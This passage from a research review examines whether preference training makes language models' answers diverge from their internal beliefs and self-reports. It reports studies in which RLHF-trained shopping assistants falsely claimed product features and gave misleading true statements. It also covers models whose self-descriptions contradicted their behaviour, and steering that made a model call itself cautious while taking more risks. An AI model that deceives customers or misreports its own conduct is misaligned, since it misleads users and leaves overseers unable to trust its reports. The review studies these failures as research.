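$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, $\mu_0$ is its average belief in those it claims are false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true, and $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means they are nearly unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, so the sign of $r$ has to be reported with the index.

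Suppose a model gives 50 statements a probability of 0.9 and another 50 a probability of 0.1. Before RLHF, it claims that 45 of the first group and 5 of the second are true. The average probability is 0.82 for the statements it claims are true and 0.18 for the others. With $\sigma_p$ at 0.4 and $q$ at 0.5, $r$ is 0.80 and the index is 0.20. After RLHF, it claims that all of the first group and 35 of the second are true. Now $r$ is 0.42 and the index is 0.58, though none of the probabilities has changed.

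In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

Part of any such rise can come from the model calling more statements true. In the invented example, only 50 of the 100 statements have a high probability, so a model that calls 85 of them true can reach a correlation of at most 0.42. A researcher can add a measure that depends less on how many statements the model calls true, such as the chance that a statement it calls true has a higher probability than one it calls false, with ties counting as half. That chance falls only from 0.90 to 0.79, because the statements the model still calls false all have a low probability.

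The index is also hard to interpret when beliefs barely vary. In another test, Liang and colleagues reported values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but they used only scenarios where the product had a stated flaw. If a model recognises the flaw every time, its beliefs are nearly constant, and the correlation could be close to zero even if its few errors were innocent.

Even so, after RLHF, when their own information showed that a product lacked a feature, both models told customers about two thirds of the time or more that it had the feature. The training helps to explain this because it rewarded immediate satisfaction, and a customer who can't see the product's features can't penalise a false claim. The share of replies with the top rating rose to more than 80%. The experiment shows that RLHF can have this effect under such a reward, but it doesn't establish how often commercial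 training, with its other data and checks, has the same effect.

A comparison with a truth probe would miss some misleading answers. RLHF also increased paltering, which means giving a false impression with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Every sentence in such an answer could fall into a cell marked "agreement". To detect paltering, a researcher has to compare what a reader would conclude from the answer with the model's belief.

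### Role-play and changes in encoded truth

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether training ever changes the truth direction along with the outputs, using characters whose beliefs differ from modern science. For example, Darwin would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. They compared false statements that a character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

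They started with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so their results don't describe what the original preference training did. They scored each statement on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. They put the character's false beliefs into the model's own replies, objected that many experts disagree, and recorded whether the model defended those beliefs. They also tested whether the model relied on the false belief when answering a related question.

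| Training | Shift toward "true" in the activations | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More extensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training on harmful advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is a case of emergent misalignment, the same kind of broad change that followed training on insecure code. Its shift of 0.28 is also for different statements from those in the other rows, namely denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of the people who committed them.

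After the simplest fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time but usually retracted the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. Its outputs had changed much more than its activations, as in Du and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models.

The more extensive character training is the most relevant case for preference training because one of its stages used DPO. The preferred answers came from another model writing in character, and the rejected ones were the original model's ordinary replies. After this training, the average cosine similarity between the new and original truth directions was only 0.40, and the models were 37.5 percentage points more likely than the starting model to deny modern facts. DPO may not have caused the shift, because the training also included fine-tuning on self-descriptions in character.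 But the result does show that training that includes a preference stage can change a model's activations as well as its answers.

The result depended on the choice of probe. With probes retrained on each character-trained model, the character's false beliefs moved toward "true", and modern facts that the character would have rejected moved toward "false". With the original model's probe, the researchers could confirm only the first shift. They also acknowledge that the probes may measure plausibility. After the simple fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, but only 0.05 of that was due to the training, so these statements must have scored about 0.38 beforehand.

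This is why the behavioural tests are valuable. A statement's probe score predicted whether the model would defend it, but only weakly (correlation 0.21). Neither measure is reliable enough alone, but a change in both is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the probe.

### A contradiction or a policy about what to say

When a model's answers change but its activations keep their old structure, we can describe the result in two ways. One is that the model contradicts itself, because it asserts something that its activations represent as false. The other is that it has one set of beliefs and has learned a policy about what to say. Similarly, a shop assistant who knowingly tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks is dishonest, but has consistent beliefs about the television.

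The policy description fits refusals and balanced political answers better. A model that declines to explain how to make a bomb hasn't asserted anything about bombs, and a list of arguments on both sides doesn't deny that either side has a case. A measure of contradiction should therefore exclude these changes in output.

The shopping assistant's answers, by contrast, contain false assertions that conflict with the model's own probabilities, so they count as contradictions between its outputs. But a single belief and a policy of pleasing customers would explain them, and the multiple-choice results suggest that the correct information was still available.

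Overconfidence may arise because the computation that produces a model's stated confidence never uses the signal that predicts success. In that case, the model isn't withholding anything or following a policy of exaggeration. This failure to use the signal is a defect, but it is a conflict between two beliefs only if the unused signal counts as a belief.

A researcher can test the policy explanation by asking for the same information in a task where a pleasing answer has no advantage. Suppose the assistant has told a customer that a television has an OLED screen, though its information doesn't specify the type. The researcher then asks it to fill in the shop's stock list. If it writes "not specified", the claim to the customer was probably a matter of policy. If it writes "OLED", the false claim has begun to guide its other work, as the characters' beliefs did after extensive training. The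 researcher should make the second request both in the same conversation and in a new one, because a model may repeat its earlier claim merely to stay consistent with the transcript.

Researchers have to specify the policy before the test. Otherwise they could attribute almost any mismatch to a policy after the fact, even a mismatch that depends on irrelevant wording. If a model's output describes a screen as OLED when the customer writes "TV" and as not OLED when the customer writes "television", no sensible policy of pleasing customers predicts the difference, so the mismatch is better described as incoherence.

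## Compare the model's self-descriptions with its behaviour

A researcher could ask the shopping assistant from the RLHF experiment whether it ever invents product features. If it said no, that self-assessment would be false, even if its other answers were consistent. Self-assessments can be about a model's traits ("I am cautious"), its likely behaviour ("I would turn over six cards"), its internal states ("I notice nothing unusual") or its confidence in an answer.

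Claims about behaviour are the easiest to check, because the researcher can give the model the task and see what it does. Claims about traits are harder to check, because a trait such as caution implies only a tendency. Claims about internal states require a separate measurement of those states, which is possible only in special cases.

### From a questionnaire to a correlation

The comparison of self-assessments with behaviour has five steps:

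1. Ask the model what it is like or what it would do, in questions that match a measurable behaviour.
2. In a new conversation, give it a task in which that behaviour can occur.
3. Repeat both under many conditions, such as different system prompts or temperatures, and keep each condition the same for the questions and the task.
4. Correlate the self-assessments with the behaviour across conditions.
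5. Do the same with checkpoints from before and after preference training.

If $s_i$ is the self-assessment and $b_i$ the behaviour in condition $i$, and a bar denotes an average, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

The correlation between self-assessment and behaviour runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the two vary together, not how accurate the self-assessments are. Suppose that under four system prompts a model says it would turn over 4, 6, 8 and 10 cards in a game of chance, and then turns over 14, 16, 18 and 20. The correlation is 1, yet each prediction is ten cards too low. Another model might say 8 every time and turn over 7, 8, 8 and 9. Its predictions are nearly right, but the correlation can't be calculated because the predictions never vary. When the self-assessment and the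 behaviour use the same unit, the researcher should also report the average error.

Noise in either measurement lowers the correlation. If $R_s$ and $R_b$ are the correlations between repeated measurements of the self-assessment and of the behaviour, a standard approximation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_s R_b}$$

With a true correlation of 0.8, fairly stable self-reports ($R_s = 0.9$) and erratic behaviour ($R_b = 0.4$), the researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.48. Making the self-reports perfectly stable would raise this only to 0.51. If the true correlation is zero, greater stability doesn't raise the observed correlation. A model can describe itself the same way every time even if the description is unrelated to its behaviour, so researchers need to measure stability and agreement with behaviour separately.

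### Stable self-reports that predict little

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found this combination in tuned models, using two questionnaires that psychologists give to people. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures self-control and the pursuit of goals.

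The study covered 18 models. Six were base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, and six were the tuned versions of those models. The other six were larger tuned models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

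The small tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than their base models did. Their answers also varied significantly less on every trait except agreeableness. The paper gives this drop as 40% to 45% in its introduction but 60% to 66% in a caption.

The tuned models' self-descriptions were also more orderly. Among these models, self-regulation scores rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism, which mostly matches research on people. Among the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably linked to self-regulation, and those links were about 60% as strong.

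Both changes could occur without the models acquiring anything like a personality. Sharpening alone makes answers more repeatable. Suppose a base model rates its own caution as 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Raising these probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaling gives 0.20, 0.72 and 0.07. The standard deviation of the ratings falls from 0.70 to 0.51, but their order from most to least likely stays the same. The links between traits could arise because a model describes itself more favourably under some prompts than others, which would raise its scores for self-control and agreeableness together and lower its score for neuroticism.

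Han and colleagues then gave the 12 tuned models four tasks adapted from psychology, which produced five measures of behaviour.

| Task | What the model does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards win points and bad ones lose them | Number of cards |
| Social bias | Pairs names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | Size of the bias |
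| Honesty | Answers factual questions, half of them involving invented entities, and rates its confidence twice | Gap between confidence and accuracy; gap between the two ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion | Whether it switches |

For each model and task, the researchers fitted a regression to predict behaviour from self-reported traits, then checked whether each coefficient had the sign that research on people would predict. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks, so the coefficient for extraversion on risk-taking should be positive. About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and only 52% of those had the expected sign, compared with 50% expected by chance.

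Larger models did somewhat better. The smaller Llama and Qwen models had the expected sign in 43% to 50% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64%, GPT-4o in 68% and Qwen3 235B in 82%. Only Qwen3 235B's result was reliably above chance.

They also told the models to adopt personas. An agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A self-controlled persona raised self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

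The main comparison uses human psychology as its standard, so it partly tests whether models resemble people. If a model reliably turned over fewer cards when it described itself as more extraverted, its self-reports would predict its behaviour, but the link would count as a failure. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of the links would be significant by chance alone, so finding 24% significant suggests that some of the self-reports carried information about behaviour, though often in an unexpected direction.

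More importantly, no base model did the behavioural tasks. The tuned models' self-reports were stable but predicted their behaviour poorly, and we can't tell whether tuning made them less predictive. The base models' self-reports were erratic and might have predicted behaviour even less well. The tuning also combined instruction tuning with preference training, so we can't isolate the effect of preference training.

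### Asking about the specific behaviour

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. A follow-up by the same group, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), therefore compared the Big Five with questions about specific acts, based on the theory of planned behaviour. For example, a model is asked whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it is cautious. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

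The researchers tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. But a model that can see its earlier answers may act in line with them, so the researchers repeated the test in separate conversations. They also measured how consistent the self-reports and the behaviour each were between the two settings.

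| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Self-reports repeat | Behaviour repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Sycophancy is the clearest case where the models' self-reports were stable but their behaviour was not. The models described their intentions in much the same way in both settings, but whether they gave in to the user depended on whether the questionnaire was still in their context. Their self-reports therefore could not predict their behaviour in both settings.

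The noise formula also applies to the other rows. For honesty, the highest correlation we could expect is about $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.45} = 0.60$, so the observed 0.53 is close to the limit. For risk-taking, the limit is about 0.31, and noise may account for much of the weak result. These limits are rough because the repeat figures compare a task that followed the questionnaire with one that didn't.

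On social bias, the models that claimed a stronger intention to avoid bias under a given condition then gave more stereotyped answers. This self-report predicts behaviour well, but in the opposite direction from what the models claim. A strong negative correlation is therefore better evidence of a false self-description than a correlation near zero.

When Kocielnik and colleagues combined the tasks, only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more stable in 75% of model-task combinations, but it didn't restore the correlation for any model that had lost it.

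### One intervention on both questionnaire and task

A questionnaire and a card game are very different prompts, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its play could come from the prompts rather than from anything inside the model. To address this, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered the model by adding a fixed direction to its activations as it ran. They used the same direction at the same strength when the model described itself and when it played.

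The study tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3. The tasks were the card game and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. One questionnaire was the Big Five, scored for the profile typical of people who take risks, and the other asked directly about risky activities such as speculative investments.

The researchers built directions in nine ways, mostly by taking a difference of averages, as they did for the truth direction. Some came from instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game. Others came from comparing situations in which the model chose many cards with situations in which it chose few. The rest came from descriptions of a risk-taking person or from Big Five profiles that never mention risk.

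They measured each effect as the difference between the answers with the direction added and the answers with it subtracted. They divided this difference by the standard deviation of the differences that random directions produced, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random directions. The table gives the median effects.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
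|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk questions) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions derived from the two kinds of description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report but in none of the 40 tests of behaviour. Directions derived from the model's own choices showed nearly the opposite pattern. Making the intervention stronger didn't make the directions from descriptions affect behaviour.

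Only the game instructions moved both, and much of that turned out to depend on wording. An instruction such as "flip as many cards as possible" also encourages large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for superficial features of this kind and removed them from each steering direction $v$ by subtracting its component along each unit vector $q$:

$$v \leftarrow v - (v \cdot q)\,q$$

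After this, the game instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while directions derived from the model's own choices kept 74%. Removing the directions that changed self-report left 92% to 97% of the effects on behaviour, so the directions that affect self-report barely overlap with those that affect behaviour. This result is stronger evidence of their separation than a low cosine similarity alone.

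The effects may still share some later processing. Other directions also moved the same output, and when the researchers deleted these from the activations at every layer, instead of from the steering direction, the share of the effect that remained fell to between 32% and 61%. But such deletions can also damage the model's ability to answer at all, so these losses are hard to interpret.

Because the two sets are nearly separate, the researchers could combine one direction from each. With $\hat{B}$ for a direction that moves behaviour, $\hat{S}$ for one that moves self-report and $\beta$ for the weight on the second, the combined direction is

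$$(1-\beta)\,\hat{B} \pm \beta\,\hat{S}$$

With a plus sign, reported and actual risk-taking moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. This shows that the mismatch is possible, but doesn't show that training produces it.

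The directions that changed behaviour were also largely specific to one game. A direction built from choices in the card game kept only 7% of its effect in the balloon game, and one built from the balloon game also lost most of its effect in the card game. Such a direction may represent a tendency to choose large quantities in a certain kind of game more than a general preference for risk. If so, we wouldn't expect it to change answers to a questionnaire about investments, and the result is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than the phrase "self-report and behaviour" suggests.

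All four models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show when the separation arose. It could well predate preference training, since Miao and Ungar found separate directions for stated confidence and actual success in a base model.

### Predicting one's own answers

A more direct test is to ask a model to predict its own answers. A correct prediction alone doesn't show self-knowledge, because an outsider might predict the same answer from general knowledge of chatbots. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) therefore compared a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it.

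Suppose model A predicts whether its reply to a prompt will begin with a vowel, and is right 60% of the time. Model B, after training on thousands of A's real replies, is right 50% of the time. A then seems to use information that isn't available from its past replies. But B may be worse at predicting anything, so it's useful to also test how well both models predict B's replies. If each model predicts its own replies better than the other model predicts them, a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

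*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises a finding that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the other models had been trained on that behaviour. This doesn't show that models observe their own processing, because a model could run the same computation that would produce its reply and then describe the result. The distinction hardly matters for testing coherence, since the self-description matches the behaviour either way. The finding counts against a strict reading of Yudkowsky's argument that the part of a model that talks has little information about the part that acts, although a short reply is much easier to predict than behaviour over a long task.

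A model's self-descriptions can come to match its behaviour without preference training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions so that the first or second word of its reply would be a random label from a set of 50. The fine-tuning included no questions about the model itself, yet the model learned to name the labels when asked what its first or second word would be. The paper restricted the model's answers to the 50 labels, though, so it may have linked each prompt to a label without representing the label as its own future word. Asking it to predict a different model's first word would help to test this explanation.

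Training can also change behaviour and self-description together. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure, though nobody had trained them to describe it. Models fine-tuned on risky choices likewise described themselves as risk-seeking. In the steering experiment, by contrast, directions taken from a model's choices hardly affected its self-report. Later work found that models can sometimes still describe their trained behaviour when the only thing trained is a single vector added to the activations, so the contrast may not be due to fine-tuning changing much more of the network than steering does.

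### Detecting a concept placed in the activations

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a test in which the researcher alters a model's internal state and so knows what a correct self-report would be. The researcher finds a direction for a concept such as bread and adds it to the model's activations, then tells the model that someone may have injected a thought and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and almost never claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none.

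The false-positive rate is essential because a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every injected concept, even though its answers didn't depend on the injection. Naming the concept is weaker evidence than detecting it, because adding a direction for bread makes the model more likely to output the word "bread" even if it hasn't detected the injection.

Lindsey tested base models too. The later version of his paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), leaves open whether the differences among post-trained models come from pretraining, post-training or both. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides more direct evidence about which training stage is responsible. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a concept in 40% to 42% of the trials that had one and in 42% of the trials that didn't, so its answers didn't show whether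 a concept was present. The researchers then tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B and fine-tuned some of them further in different ways.

| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (percentage points) | Concept detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Published checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 | 3.5% |
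| Supervised checkpoint, then more fine-tuning on preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Supervised checkpoint, then DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Supervised checkpoint, then DPO on shuffled preferences | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Supervised checkpoint, then DPO on reversed preferences | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Base model, then DPO only | +8.4 | 2.4% |

The published supervised checkpoint claimed to detect a concept more often when there was none than when there was one. The model's reports first followed the state of its activations after the DPO stage. A default of saying no can't explain this, because a model that always said no would score zero in the middle column.

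Additional training alone can't explain it either, since further supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers failed, while DPO on 5,000 preference pairs worked. The subject of the pairs mattered little, because every type of data was sufficient and none was necessary. The effect seems to depend on comparing a better answer with a worse one, although the researchers didn't establish why.

They did trace part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features late in the network push the answer toward "No" by default. An injected concept activates many features in earlier layers, which together suppress these late features. When the researchers set the late features back to their usual levels during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The pattern was much weaker in the base model.

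DPO created a connection between the model's internal states and its reports, which is good evidence against the claim that preference training always weakens such connections. But the evidence concerns one kind of report in an artificial situation, and the ability is weak. After the published DPO stage, OLMo both detected and named the concept in only 3.5% of trials.

The ability also depends on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B could tell with 75.2% accuracy whether it had received an injection. Adding a document that supported the idea of machine introspection lowered its accuracy to 37.9%, mainly because the false positive rate rose to 97%. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accurate information about how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. Text that helps one model report injections may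 lead another to report them when there are none.

Some researchers have suspected that injection merely makes a model more likely to answer "yes". One informal experiment posted online found a similar shift on control questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. The same author later found that a model could still do better than chance on a version of the task with no yes or no answer, so a bias toward "yes" explains only part of the effect.

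DPO may also connect internal states with choices. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Berg and Kaiser (2026) injected positive or negative valence, roughly a representation of good or bad, into the hidden states of OLMo 2 32B. The injection hardly affected the base model's choices, but it began to affect them during DPO. The directions for valence were almost the same at every training stage, so training seems to have changed how the model used a representation it already had. The paper also reports that self-reports follow states measured by probes in some models, but only weakly in Gemma 3.

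### Trained denials of inner states

Developers train many assistants to deny having feelings or consciousness. Such a denial may conflict with something the model says elsewhere, but it can't be marked true or false unless the researcher has an independent measure of the state it denies. Bayes' rule shows how much information it carries:

$$\frac{P(\text{state} \mid \text{denial})}{P(\text{no state} \mid \text{denial})} = \frac{P(\text{state})}{P(\text{no state})} \times \frac{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{state})}{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{no state})}$$

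If training makes a model deny a state 99% of the time whether or not the state exists, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the denial is not evidence either way. The same would be true if training made a model claim to be conscious equally often whether or not it was.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied when models stop making these denials. They told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focus and stay with the present state, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. They chose this wording because it doesn't trigger the usual disclaimers. In the control conditions, the models got the question after writing about Roman history, after generating ideas about consciousness, or with no preparation.

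After the instruction to focus on focus, six of the seven models reported an experience in all or nearly all trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 66%. In the controls, six of the seven almost never did. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which reported an experience in 100% of trials with no preparation, 82% after the history task and 22% after the task about consciousness.

Berg and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B using sparse autoencoder features labelled as related to deception and role-play. After giving the model the same self-referential instruction, they asked whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they amplified them. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. The researchers suggest that models may be role-playing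 when they deny experience rather than when they claim it.

This reading depends on the features doing what their labels suggest. Critics have argued that suppressing them may have changed something other than deception. One of the six features concerned maintaining a role by hiding that one is artificial. Amplifying it made the model deny being conscious, when it ought to have made the model pose as human and so claim consciousness. The TruthfulQA test also compares suppression with amplification, so it can't show whether suppression made the model more honest or amplification made it less honest.

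The instruction may explain much of the first result. Under it, the model must avoid abstract, third-person explanations, which leaves first-person description as the natural way to continue. None of the controls calls for that style. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that models could be imitating human introspective writing without representing it as a role. They argue that steering is unlikely to have weakened RLHF's restrictions in general, because steering the same features produced no systematic change in violent, sexual or other content that training discourages. But they don't rule out a narrower effect on the trained denials.

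Other writers are sceptical. The forum post *claude and performative uncertainty* describes the denials and affirmations as depending on whether the prompt happens to avoid the disclaimer. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and names the work by Berg and colleagues as the study closest to its own. In one informal experiment, a forum user had Claude write prompts for Gemini and GPT-4o, and both models began to claim self-awareness. Their vocabulary also became more poetic, which suggests that they were partly continuing the style of the prompts. A few conversations without controls can't establish more than that.

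Berg and colleagues say that base models will be needed to separate trained denials from whatever lies beneath them, but training shapes a base model's answers too. Their paper cites earlier work in which both base and tuned 52-billion-parameter models agreed consistently, at rates of 80% to 95%, with statements such as that they had phenomenal consciousness. A base model learns from text by people, who nearly all consider themselves conscious, so we would expect it to agree whatever its own states are.

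Testers can still record the contradiction between a model's affirmation and its denial. But the prompt about focus may change what the model is computing, so the two answers might describe different states. In that case, the change in answer wouldn't count as frame dependence.

Concept injection is one of the few methods that allow a model's denial to be checked. At the strength used for this comparison, the tuned Gemma model denied detecting anything in 89% of trials with an injected concept. When the researchers removed the model's refusal direction, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model therefore contained some information about the injected concepts that it had not reported.

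Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the willingness to say yes. With $H$ for the detection rate, $F$ for the false-positive rate and $z$ for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve, the ability is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$d'$ is infinite when the false-positive rate is exactly zero, so the estimates here assume a true rate of 0.1% for the tuned model. On that assumption, $d'$ is about 1.85 before the refusal direction is removed and 1.81 afterwards, so removing it made the model much more likely to report a concept but no better at telling whether one was present. The base model's $d'$ is about zero. A low detection rate after preference training can therefore come from a learned bias against answering yes, even when training has improved the model's ability to detect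 concepts, so a comparison of checkpoints has to include false-positive rates as well as detection rates.

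## Find out whether preference training is the cause

Suppose a researcher finds residual contradictions in 12% of linked question sets for a base model and in 18% for the chat assistant built from it. Unlike the base model, the assistant answers in a chat format and has gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If the format added 2 percentage points, supervised fine-tuning 3 and the checkable tasks 2, preference training must have lowered the figure by 1 point. Comparing only the base model and the assistant, as Moore and colleagues did, can't distinguish this case from one in which preference training added all 6 points.

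The effect of the chat format is the easiest of the four to isolate, because the researcher can ask every checkpoint the same questions with and without the format. Separating the effects of the training stages requires comparing different models. The simplest comparison uses checkpoints that developers have published after each stage. Training copies of one model on the same data by different methods is more informative. The most informative design changes only one ingredient of preference training, either the reward or the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

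### Published checkpoints from each stage

The OLMo and Tülu projects publish checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested these checkpoints and the base model for OLMo-2-7B. In each prompt, they assigned a one-word task to each of several entities, added a block of distracting words, and then asked for one entity's task. They also trained a probe to recover the right task from the model's activations.

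The base model answered 194 of 400 prompts wrongly. The number of wrong answers fell to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after the final stage, so supervised fine-tuning accounts for 136 of the 146 errors that disappeared. If we treat the prompts at each stage as independent samples, the drop from 58 to 49 is smaller than its standard error of about 10.

The probe's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. The correlation between how the probe and the model's output ranked the possible answers also rose, from 0.367 to 0.667. If preference training separated a model's answers from its activations, we would expect wrong answers to become more common at the DPO stage while the probe stayed accurate. That didn't happen. But this is a weak test of the claim, because the task only requires a model to look something up in its prompt,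 and a wrong answer would not have pleased a rater. Ravulapalli and Chadha also describe their comparisons as observational, and they haven't released all the data and code behind them.

A correct probe doesn't prove that the output has lost information. Suppose the right answer is A or B, and the model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model answers A every time, and a probe of its activations could find the right answer whenever the model gets it wrong. But the score for B also reveals the right answer, so the information reached the output.

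A researcher can check for this by training a second classifier on the output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did so for Pythia-1.4B, a small base model. They detected no advantage for the activation-based classifier on the fully pretrained model's errors.

In a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on code, they saw something closer to the split that critics describe. Over 2,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on prompts with ten entities fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe's accuracy showed no trend. This run used no preference data, so this kind of gap can widen without preference training.

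However, the evidence that the activations kept the information is weak. The comparison covered only five checkpoints, and in a related analysis of training on a coding reward, the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 86.4% to 79.2%. The accuracy of a probe fitted once to the base model fell to 71.4%. Using only the second probe would have made the drop in accuracy look about twice as large, so it is best to refit the probe at every checkpoint and report the results of both methods.

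### Why the stage alone doesn't settle it

Each stage has its own training data and method. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined two lines of OLMo 3 models trained with the same sequence of methods on different data. The Think line's supervised fine-tuning examples came from two reasoning models. The Instruct line started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and used examples from a wider range of sources.

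The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows how this diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO would have looked nearly harmless to someone who tested only Think, but responsible for about a third of the loss to someone who tested only Instruct. It may have had little effect on Think because little diversity was left to remove. DPO's effect on contradictions could also depend on the model it starts from, so a small change in one model doesn't show that DPO would have been harmless in another.

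Diversity can be hard to tell apart from incoherence. The Think model's answers to PRISM's value-laden prompts had become similar in phrasing but still contradicted each other more than they supported each other. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't determine whether this reflected a range of views or an incoherent model.

They also separated the effect of format from the effect of training by inserting an empty reasoning section, which made the Think models answer directly. Accuracy fell on many tasks, but diversity didn't recover, so the written reasoning hadn't caused the loss of diversity.

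Results from one model family may also not hold for others. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages in each of seven families: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and a later checkpoint trained on preferences or rewards. When copies of each model played repeated games, letting them see 40 past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point for the base models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 at the later stage.

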